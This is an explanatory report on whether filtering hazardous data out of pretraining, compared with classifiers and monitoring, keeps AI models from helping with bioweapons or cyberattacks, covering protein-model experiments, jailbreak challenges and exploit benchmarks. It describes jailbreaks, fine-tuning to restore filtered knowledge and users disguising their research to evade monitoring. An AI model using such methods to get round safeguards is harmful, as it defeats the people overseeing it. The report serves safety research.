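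A developer can also switch the modules on in any combination. With filtering, each combination needs its own training run. Roland and colleagues needed five times the compute to produce five filtered models, while the modular model took one run. A developer could turn on the virology module only for vetted laboratories, or delete the modules before publishing the weights. A simpler way to get much of this is to train one filtered model and then fine-tune a separate adapter for each hazardous subject. The adapters worked about as well as the modules when every text had a label, but no better than ordinary filtering when half the labels were missing.

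It isn't clear how well either method would work with a real classifier's mistakes. In the tests with deliberately missing labels, the researchers chose the unlabelled texts at random. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as descriptions of a dangerous technique that appears only in an unusual format. If it misses every text of one kind, the model has no labelled examples from which to learn to store that knowledge in the removable part. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question, and say that Anthropic has not applied their method to its production models.

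### Models of proteins and genomes

Protein language models learn from millions of proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, much as text models learn from sentences. Researchers use them to predict which mutations will damage a protein or to design new proteins. Because the same abilities might help someone design a more dangerous virus, some developers have left viral sequences out of the pretraining data.

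Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes all animals and plants. ESM3-open, the open-weight version of a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its performance on other proteins, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

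Black and colleagues tested the durability of Evo 2's filter in 2025. According to Maiwald and colleagues, fine-tuning on the excluded viral genomes improved some of the capabilities the filter was meant to limit. But there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody can tell how much of the filter's effect the fine-tuning reversed.

Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered models themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model from Meta, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens to predict hidden letters in protein sequences. The filters ranged from removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the database entries) to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms (4.8%).

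Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting viral sequences, and the effect was greater in larger models. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. The researchers also compared the models' rankings of how harmful mutations are with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. As unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their average correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 for both filtered and unfiltered models.

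The averages combine very different results for different viruses. In the largest model, the average correlation for viral proteins fell by 0.124, but most of this drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, it fell by only 0.018. ESM-2 models are good at predicting retroviral proteins and fairly poor at predicting those of most other viruses, so filtering had little else to remove. Anthropic's filtering experiment had the same limitation, because its text model knew little about weapons. A protein model that is better at influenza might lose much more, but this experiment can't confirm that.

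### The cost of restoring the lost performance

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out. They checked performance only at intervals, so they give the compute needed for full recovery as a range. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and costs a little over $3 at their prices.

| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences (exaFLOP) | Ranking viral mutations (exaFLOP) |
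|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive case cost between $47 and $79 and took at most about 0.4% of the compute used to pretrain the model. The first column of results covers the group of viruses on which performance took longest to recover at 650 million parameters, most of which infect bacteria. At that size, recovering performance on known dangerous pathogens took only 1.2–1.7 exaFLOP. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but the loss was small compared with the gain on viral ones.

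Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring a filtered model could become an obstacle for much larger models, but their data support this only weakly. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the models needed both more tokens and more compute per token to recover. Between 650 million and 3 billion, the greater compute per token could account for the entire increase in cost. If the number of tokens stopped growing, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000, which is not much for anyone able to run it.

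In Rathi and Radford's text experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of the original training compute to relearn medicine, while Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models needed a larger share of the original tokens. A difference in training may explain this, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount at every size.

### Can a model infer the missing sequences?

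Filtering sequences is easier than filtering text in one respect. Databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a developer can find nearly all the viral entries without a classifier. But evolution has left related proteins in many organisms, and all proteins are subject to the same physics, so a model might infer what a viral protein looks like from the proteins left after filtering.

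The protein models did this less than one might expect. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance dropped on those families but hardly at all on others. This suggests the models had learned each family largely from its own sequences. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but at 650 million parameters it raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

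Some knowledge carried over from non-viral proteins to viral ones. Filtering harmed predictions of how mutations affect a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how they affect fitness, meaning how well the protein or virus functions. Stability depends more on general physics, which a model can learn from any protein. The researchers also fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained 0.091 behind.

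These results come from one model design and a single training run for each setting. Maiwald and colleagues expect filtering to work less well for newer protein models that look up related sequences while making a prediction. Similarly, filtered text models can still answer questions about a passage in the prompt.

An attacker can also find data more easily for a protein model than for a text model, because most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases. For text models, O'Brien and colleagues hoped that the difficulty of collecting suitable papers would slow attackers down. The weak transfer between viral families is still a reason to restrict new protein data. If a model can learn a family well only from that family's own sequences, keeping newly discovered dangerous sequences out of public databases would deny attackers the data they need to fine-tune a filtered model on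 that family.

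## Why do frontier developers not rely on filtering alone?

The published experiments mostly tested filters on small models that worked from memory. A company that sells access to a large model can instead leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to block its misuse. Anthropic chose this approach for knowledge about chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on its safeguards against misuse, explained why in a post on X in early 2026.

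### Wei's argument

Wei granted filtering's main advantage, which is that a model with little knowledge of a dangerous subject can't help with it, even if someone jailbreaks the model or steals its weights. But when Anthropic removed only texts directly related to chemical and biological weapons, the model's abilities in those fields fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that a strong enough filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The model would then be much less useful for science, and Anthropic wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth the loss.

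He also expected filtering to achieve less as models do more of their own research, because an agent that can find a paper doesn't need to remember it. He said Anthropic had also tried filtering this kind of data but didn't gain enough assurance. It isn't clear whether "this kind of data" means the pages a search returns or training examples of models doing research.

Anthropic preferred classifiers because it can extend them to new threats and update them when someone finds a new jailbreak. Wei limited this conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He didn't rule out filtering out material on subjects with little legitimate use, or papers about the methods developers use to keep AI systems under control.

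Half a year earlier, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had been more hopeful about filtering, and O'Brien welcomed their results as similar to his own team's. The two accounts from Anthropic don't necessarily conflict. The small drop on WMDP that Chen and colleagues reported was promising for a first experiment, but it is not much for a company that has to show its model won't significantly help a novice. They also left it to future work to measure how much of the lost ability a well-chosen prompt could restore.

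### What Anthropic filtered for Claude Opus 4

In the online discussion of Wei's post, one participant claimed that Anthropic had already filtered weapons-related texts out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to keep the model below the company's danger threshold. The model did not end up clearly below that threshold.

Anthropic's descriptions of the model's training data and safeguards don't confirm this. The model's *System Card* (2025) mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, but doesn't name the subjects that the classification removed. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) has a table of deployment measures that doesn't include a pretraining filter. This omission is weak evidence either way, since pretraining filtering happens long before deployment.

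Both documents explain the stricter safeguards. Anthropic's third safety level, ASL-3, applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

One of the tests behind this decision was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic gave one group only ordinary internet resources and let the others also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans:

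| Help available | Average score |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 |

Opus 4 raised the score 2.53-fold. Anthropic had judged that a rise of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that a fivefold rise would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8-fold, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3. All participants made critical errors, so even the better plans would have failed.

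Other tests suggest that Opus 4's practical competence had grown more than its factual knowledge. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. But it clearly beat its predecessor on two long virology tasks, mainly because it was better at designing molecular sequences. The evidence is mixed, since people graded the 33 answers by hand and Anthropic considers the scores unreliable. Outside experts also found some of Opus 4's answers more accurate and complete than before. If the improvement in design came from better reasoning and tool use, though, a filter would have done little to prevent it.

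Anthropic also gave Opus 4 search tools when testing its knowledge. To bring the model safely below the threshold, a filter would have had to lower its performance even with search available. This is a much stricter requirement than lowering the score of a model that works from memory.

### What the classifiers can and can't do

Anthropic calls its classifiers Constitutional Classifiers because they start from a written set of rules. The rules describe prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that may be acceptable but are close to dangerous ones. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each category, and Anthropic trains other language models on these examples to screen conversations as they happen. For Opus 4, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

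Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to bypass an earlier version of its classifiers and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded with the first question, only four got through all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. This is good evidence that classifiers work, but Anthropic cautions that the ones it deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to bypass.

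Repairing a classifier is also far quicker than closing a gap in a filter, which requires repeating pretraining. In one test, the company took jailbreaks from the earlier half of its records, had a language model write many variations, and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30–40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

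On a set of advanced biology questions, the repair also raised the share that the classifier wrongly blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. Wei's objection that filtering harms useful research therefore applies to classifiers too, but the harm is easier to limit because Anthropic can adjust a classifier or exempt vetted scientists.

Even so, the company didn't expect the classifiers to always work. It estimated that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on 10–20% of days, or fewer. On those days, an attacker would get less from a filtered model than from an unfiltered one.

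Classifiers can also fail because nobody switched them on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, which produced around 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had not noticed the problem earlier and revised its past risk assessment. Pretraining filtering can't be left off on one platform in this way, because every copy of the model has the same gaps in its knowledge.

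These are arguments for using both filtering and screening. The two safeguards would protect best if they failed in different cases, which depends on how the developer builds them. Chen and colleagues' best filter was a small Constitutional Classifier, trained by the same method as the classifiers that screen conversations. If the written rules overlook a dangerous technique, texts about it could stay in the corpus, and answers about it could also pass the screen.

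### O'Brien's reply

O'Brien, writing for himself and not for the institutions behind *Deep Ignorance*, thanked Wei for sharing the company's experience but thought it was not enough to settle the matter. He wanted to know how much dangerous abilities had declined compared with harmless knowledge of neighbouring subjects. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. He also asked whether, if the model had lost useful knowledge, the company had tried to restore it by fine-tuning on safe texts. He thought the choice of test mattered, because textbook questions like those in WMDP and MMLU may give different results from tasks that experts design for agents. Finally, he asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

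What replaces the filtered documents matters especially for Wei's claim about science. O'Brien's team found that replacing the flagged texts with more general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. Based on these results, O'Brien thought a model could keep a college-level understanding of biology while losing dangerous abilities, but he agreed that it would be hard to make simple filters precise.

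His last question is fair, because Wei's post mixes findings with predictions. Wei reports the effects of narrow and broad filtering as findings but gives no numbers, and he only predicts the heavy loss to science and the growing importance of search. Small experiments would have been affordable. Another participant in the discussion estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. This is plausible, since dividing $20,000 by the GPU-hours that O'Brien's team used on a slightly larger model gives about $1.30 per GPU-hour. Experiments on models the size of Claude would cost far more, and O'Brien said that a lack of computing power had held up research on how filtering scales.

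Better filters and replacement documents could answer the objection about science, but they wouldn't help against an agent that looks things up.

### One base model, two versions

O'Brien also questioned whether everyone needs the same model. Perhaps only a small group of scientists benefits from knowledge that could also help a weapon-maker, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A developer could then pretrain one model on filtered data and make two versions of it after midtraining. The general version would go straight to the usual post-training and serve more than 99% of users. O'Brien guessed that it might be useful up to the level of a first-year doctoral student. The restricted version would first be pretrained further on the removed texts and other sensitive material, and only registered users such as biologists could use it.

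The developer would have to run post-training twice. Based on Olmo 3's schedule, a second version would add about a sixth to the training time, plus the extra pretraining. That is much less than training two models from scratch would require. With the removable modules of Roland and colleagues, the developer would avoid even this extra training.

Anthropic already separates its users in a simpler way, by exempting vetted organisations from some of the classifiers' restrictions. The two schemes differ most when safeguards fail. Someone who gets past the classifiers can draw on everything the model knows, whereas someone who jailbreaks O'Brien's general version still has a model that never trained on the removed texts. Contractors who used only the general version during the eleven-month gap would also have had a model without that training.

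Developers could filter the general version of a model and keep the dangerous knowledge in a restricted version, but this relies on that knowledge being useful to only a few people. A doctor with an unusual patient or a student choosing a research topic may not know in advance that they need the restricted version. The developer also has to protect that version from theft and decide who counts as a legitimate biologist. The general version can still search for the information that was filtered out of its training data.

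### What other developers say they filter

O'Brien accepts that developers can reasonably disagree about these trade-offs for closed-weight models, which have other safeguards. He considers filtering or something similar necessary for open-weight models, which lack those safeguards.

OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card quoted in Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that OpenAI had also hinted at some filtering for its closed-weight model GPT-4o. She called the companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and partly because of copyright risks. Open-weight developers don't seem to publish much more. In a discussion on O'Brien's page, a reader remarked on how little they had released about data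 filtering.

If a company says it filtered its data but reports neither the share of documents removed nor a comparison with an unfiltered model, outsiders cannot tell whether the filter resembled the one in *Deep Ignorance* or removed only the most obvious texts.

### Three routes back to a missing fact

Even if a filter works, the model can still get a missing fact by searching for it, reading a document the user supplies, or working it out from related knowledge. The evidence differs considerably between these routes.

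Search works in some cases. In Anthropic's tests of computational biology, models sometimes earned very high scores by looking up the answer in the scientific literature or recalling it, instead of doing the required analysis. But search is not always enough for models or people. Opus 4 had search tools for the 33 weapons questions and still did no better than experts on almost half of them. In the weapons-planning trial, people who had only internet access scored 25%.

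The trial doesn't show where Claude's advantage came from. Claude may have supplied facts from its training data that the others couldn't find, or it may have been better at finding and combining facts, since participants could use its research tool. A trial that gave one group a filtered model and another an unfiltered one, both with search, would separate these explanations. If both groups did equally well, Wei would be right that filtering adds little for agents.

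Missing knowledge could still matter even when an agent can search for it. Suppose a project needs 20 obscure facts, and an agent finds each one correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent, it gets all 20 right in about 36% of attempts, while a model that remembers each fact with 99% reliability does so in about 82%. The gap shrinks as agents get better at checking what they find, and it is much smaller for a project that depends on one or two facts.

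The evidence that filtered models can regain missing knowledge is strongest for documents in the prompt. When given the right abstract, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues performed nearly as well as the unfiltered one. However, the researchers chose the abstract, while a novice would have to know what was missing and recognise a paper that supplied it. An agent could do this for the novice, in which case supplying documents would become part of search.

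Inference from related knowledge has the least evidence behind it. Participants in the discussion of Wei's post pointed out that people once worked out these technologies from more basic knowledge, so a sufficiently capable model could do the same. That is possible in principle, but those people also ran experiments. The available results suggest that small models infer little. The filtered models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* could not work out medicine from the biology they had kept, and Maiwald and colleagues' protein models recovered only part of their lost knowledge of viruses from other proteins. None of these models could reason at length as current models do, so inference may become more important.

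Wei found that narrow filtering had little effect, possibly because large models infer what the filter removed or because the filter missed many documents. A developer could distinguish these explanations by training several models on filtered corpora that still contain different numbers of hazardous documents. If the models score well above chance on tests of dangerous knowledge even as that number approaches zero, inference is the likely cause.

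### Can a developer watch or block the search?

One participant in the discussion extended Wei's argument, saying that an agent could find dangerous knowledge through search even after perfect filtering. The developer would then have to train the agent not to do so or monitor its work, and if either method worked reliably, the filter would be unnecessary.

Filtering still helps when monitoring sometimes fails, because a filtered agent has to look up hazardous information, and the developer can observe its search queries and the pages it opens. When an unfiltered model answers from memory, the developer can examine only the conversation. If a filtered agent needs 20 hazardous facts and monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each lookup, the chance of catching at least one is 88%, assuming the lookups are independent. The actual chance is lower, since a user who finds one good disguise can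 use it for every lookup. Even so, many chances to catch someone can make up for a mediocre monitor.

McPhillips of CNN reported in September 2026, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that Anthropic had blocked several accounts after activity that could support bioweapons development. In the company's five case studies, users had got around regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their research. Monitoring can therefore catch some people who hide what they are doing, but the cases don't show how many it misses.

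A developer can also switch off its own search tool or block certain sites, whereas knowledge in the weights is available whenever the model runs, including to anyone who steals the weights. But users can search elsewhere and paste the results into the prompt, so blocking search mostly leaves them with more of the work. The pasted text still has to pass the classifiers.

The developer can do none of this with an open-weight model. Filtering still makes users find the missing material, but this slows them down less if the model is good at searching, a skill developers deliberately train.

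## Does leaving cyber tasks out of reinforcement learning keep cyber capability low?

Developers train models to search and to program because both skills are useful for almost everything, including some things developers want to prevent. Cyber offence depends so heavily on programming that reward design looks like a better way to limit it than filtering pretraining data. The simplest approach is to leave hacking exercises out of reinforcement learning and train on everything else.

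Anthropic's models from 2026 offer something close to a natural experiment, because the company says it did not deliberately train some of them on cybersecurity tasks and has published results from the same hacking tests for several models. Claude Opus 5, one of the models not deliberately trained on these tasks, was far better at attacking software than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But it was worse at building working attacks than Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for such work at the time. It is hard to tell how much of that gap came from leaving out cybersecurity training, because the two models probably differ in other ways too.

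The tests distinguish finding a vulnerability from writing an exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. Many flaws only crash the program, and turning a crash into control of the program can take much more work.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, largely because the model was so good at writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared it with earlier Claude models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software. With two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of the intended flaws, and Opus 4.6 for 15. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, but the UK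 government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own tests that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, in a field that was already improving rapidly.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, and its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic itself made the slightly weaker claim that it had not explicitly trained these capabilities and that they followed from general improvements.

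A model can practise a lot of security work without explicit training in it. Suppose that, in an ordinary coding task, the model has to repair a program that crashes on a damaged image file. The bug may well be a vulnerability, and to fix it, the model has to find which part of the file triggers the crash and what goes wrong inside the program. An attacker would start the same way, although nobody would class the task as hacking.

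*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), by an outside researcher, speculates that explicit RL training caused most of the jump in cyber skill, rather than a research breakthrough or a larger pretraining run. The guess is plausible because hacking provides the quick feedback that RL depends on. The research organisation METR noticed a similar pattern in a later model, Mythos 5.1, though it was testing AI research rather than hacking. In comments included in the model's system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each release, METR found the model especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of objective feedback.

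Both accounts of Mythos Preview could be largely right. A lot of RL on programming tasks with checkable results might have produced the jump in cyber capability even if none of those tasks was about security. In that case, leaving hacking exercises out of RL would do little to keep later models from learning to hack.

### What Anthropic says it left out

Anthropic has since tried to limit cyber skill in some of the models it sells to the public. It said it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Opus 4.7, which could mean filtering data, withholding cyber tasks or penalising cyber skill. Its later statements are more specific. Anthropic says it did not optimise Sonnet 5 for cyber capabilities, and that the model's skill in this area probably comes from its general abilities. Anthropic writes in the July 2026 system card for Opus 5 that it "did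 not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks.

Press reports made this sound more active. SecurityWeek wrote that Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks and presented the model's weaker exploit development as deliberate. But a developer can decide not to add hacking exercises without checking whether its other coding tasks teach the same skills. To withhold all the tasks that teach them, it would have to search all its RL environments for tasks like the damaged image file, and it's unclear from Anthropic's statement whether it did.

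The statement also concerns deliberate training on tasks, not the pretraining data. Opus 5's card, like Opus 4's, mentions data filtering but doesn't name the subjects Anthropic removed. Opus 5 was therefore probably trained on plenty of security texts, and its results are evidence about the effect of withholding practice from a model that has already learned about security from text.

### Four tests

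ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write an exploit that works with V8's defences switched on. Automatic checks record which of 16 milestones the model reaches, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code. Anthropic made ten runs per flaw, or 410 in all. In half of them, the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early.

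Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The software is fully patched and the model gets no hints about the target, so the model has to find a flaw by itself and then start to exploit it. A crash that violates memory safety scores 0.2, and taking over the program's execution scores 1.

Anthropic developed the Firefox test with Mozilla, the browser's maker. It starts from 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147. The model being tested gets five attempts at each group and has to build an exploit that copies a secret file. A partial exploit earns half credit. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so success would not be enough to attack a real user.

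CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a cyberattack with several stages that depend on one another. The simulated networks have defensive monitoring and employees who vary in how careful they are. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. Anthropic used nine of them.

Anthropic switched off its safeguards for all four tests, so they measure what the models can do and not what users can get from them. The last column of the table gives the share of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 that Opus 5 made up:

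*(Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)*

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of lead made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Firefox, at least a partial exploit | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
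| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 gained a lot of cyber capability without deliberate cyber training. Full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5 two months later. The conclusion doesn't depend on how Anthropic trained Opus 4.8, because any cyber training it had would make Opus 5's gain without such training more striking.

Opus 5 also still trailed Mythos 5, mainly in exploitation. It was about as good at finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz but produced fewer than a third as many full exploits. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi writes that Opus 5 is "very clearly closer" to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8 on such dangerous tasks. That is true of the first four measures in the table but not of the last two.

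The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is clearest for Firefox, where Opus 5 wrote 131 full exploits in 250 attempts and Mythos 5 wrote 221. It is less certain in OSS-Fuzz, where the two models together produced only 17 full exploits, split 4 to 13. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 5% of the time.

The 410 ExploitBench runs include ten on each flaw, and runs on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the evidence is closer to 41 independent observations than to 410. The difference between 24% and 32% of runs is therefore less convincing than it would be if all the runs were independent. In CyScenarioBench, one challenge is worth 11 percentage points, which is more than the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

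### Why exploits can improve without hacking practice

In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes it has been given, so the partial scores reflect the early steps of exploitation more than the ability to find vulnerabilities, although Anthropic reads them as a measure of the latter. Comparing the partial and full scores shows that Opus 4.8 turned 13% of its partial successes into full exploits, Opus 5 turned 60%, and Mythos 5 turned 98%.

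As in Wang and colleagues' algebra problems, success rates multiply across steps, so small gains in reliability can make a large difference. Suppose the second half of an exploit consists of five equally hard steps and the model must get all of them right. If errors are independent, the success rate per step is the fifth root of the rate for the whole:

| Model | Partial exploits completed | Implied success per step |
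|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 13% | 66% |
| Opus 5 | 60% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | 98% | 99.6% |

Five steps is an arbitrary choice, but any similar number leads to the same conclusion. Opus 5 only had to become moderately more reliable at each step to complete exploits almost five times as often.

Training on ordinary programming tasks could produce that improvement. A model that gets better at reading unfamiliar code, testing a guess and recovering from its mistakes will also get better at most steps of an exploit. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest general gains over Opus 4.8 were in agentic coding, computer use and long tasks, which fits this explanation.

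Ordinary programming is less likely to account for the final rise from 90% to more than 99%. Some steps of an exploit, such as getting around the protections that V8 puts between a web page and the rest of the browser, rarely come up in normal work. Practice on hacking exercises would help most with these steps, so a model without it should be good at finding flaws but struggle to finish exploits, as Opus 5 does.

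The same multiplication applies when an attacker has to combine several flaws. Anthropic claims that an unreleased research model combined four flaws to get through several layers of Chrome's defences, according to the Czech site Root.cz (*Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*). Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the article gives no evidence that anyone has repeated them.

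### An independent test with almost no gap

AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In findings that Anthropic printed word for word, AISI concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

The easiest of the three ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. Opus 5 completed it in eight of ten attempts, which AISI considers comparable to the Mythos models. "Doing Life" is a similar network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, but on average it completed fewer steps than they did.

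The third range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in three of ten attempts. Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview. So Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, did better than Mythos 5 on one range, equally well on another and slightly worse on the third.

These results may differ from Anthropic's because the ranges test different skills. AISI builds them around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Combining these takes patience and good organisation, which a model can learn from any long task, but seldom requires writing an exploit from scratch. This explanation is incomplete, however, because CyScenarioBench also tests organisation more than exploit writing, and Mythos 5 was well ahead on it.

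Chance may explain part of the difference. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, so a moderate gap could easily go undetected. The easiest cyber range may also be too easy to distinguish between strong models.

AISI adds that its ranges are small and undefended during the attack, and that the model starts with access to the network. It concludes that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it is inside. This is a poor result for a developer who hoped that leaving cyber tasks out of reinforcement learning would keep a model below that level, even if the model writes fewer exploits than Mythos 5.

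### Other explanations for the exploitation gap

The most obvious alternative explanation is model size. Anthropic does not publish its models' parameter counts, but Opus 5 is faster than Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, and costs half as much, which suggests that Opus 5 is smaller. thezvi suspects that size is a key reason for the gap, because larger models gain more on the hardest and most complex tasks than on everyday ones.

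Scores on Anthropic's general capability index are some evidence that size doesn't explain why Opus 5 is worse at exploits than Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Fable 5 scored 161. If Opus 5 were worse at exploits just because it was a weaker model overall, it should have scored lower. The cause seems to be specific to cyber tasks, which would be consistent with a lack of practice.

But an index built from many tests can miss a difference that shows only on the hardest tasks, and Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risk suggests that this one did. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated biology and chemistry tests, yet Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in those fields. Leaving out cyber tasks can't have caused that difference, so Opus 5 seems to have been weaker at the most demanding work in general, which probably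 explains some of the exploitation gap too.

The comparison also depends on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Anthropic describes it as far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 was trained on hacking exercises, the gap between it and Opus 5 partly reflects what those exercises add. If it wasn't, as Anthropic says was the case for Mythos Preview, leaving the exercises out of Opus 5's training can't explain the gap, because neither model had them. When Anthropic compares the two models' test results, it attributes Opus 5's skill to general improvements but doesn't explain how Mythos 5's training differed.

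Text in the training data could have raised some of the scores. The flaws in ExploitBench come from a public list, and Opus 5's training data, which run to May 2026, may include explanations of the flaws or even published exploits. If so, its gain over Opus 4.8 would overstate its gain in skill. CyScenarioBench avoids this problem by using private scenarios, and Opus 5's gain there was fairly small, about nine points. But memorization can't explain all of the improvement, because Opus 5 also doubled Opus 4.8's success rate on OSS-Fuzz, where the software was fully patched and the model had to find flaws by itself.

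Finally, Opus 5 may have had more security practice than Anthropic intended. Public code repositories contain many repairs of security flaws, often unlabeled, and AI developers use such repositories to make coding tasks. If Opus 5 trained on thousands of these repairs, its gain over Opus 4.8 shows what happens when a developer leaves out only some cyber tasks. A stricter developer might then keep cyber capability lower than Anthropic did, while weakening the model's programming skill more.

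### The models that followed

The gap closed quickly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, from 1 September 2026, wrote full exploits in 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs and in 98% of the Firefox attempts. In OSS-Fuzz, it produced 17 full exploits but found flaws in 78.7% of targets, slightly fewer than Opus 5. The share of targets with flaws found in that test seems to have levelled off, and all the later progress seems to have been in exploitation.

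Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test the company reported. Opus 5, released 60 days before Opus 5.5, had been clearly behind the Mythos models. In his review of Opus 5, thezvi had predicted that keeping to an Opus-sized model and not training on cyber tasks would not work for long.

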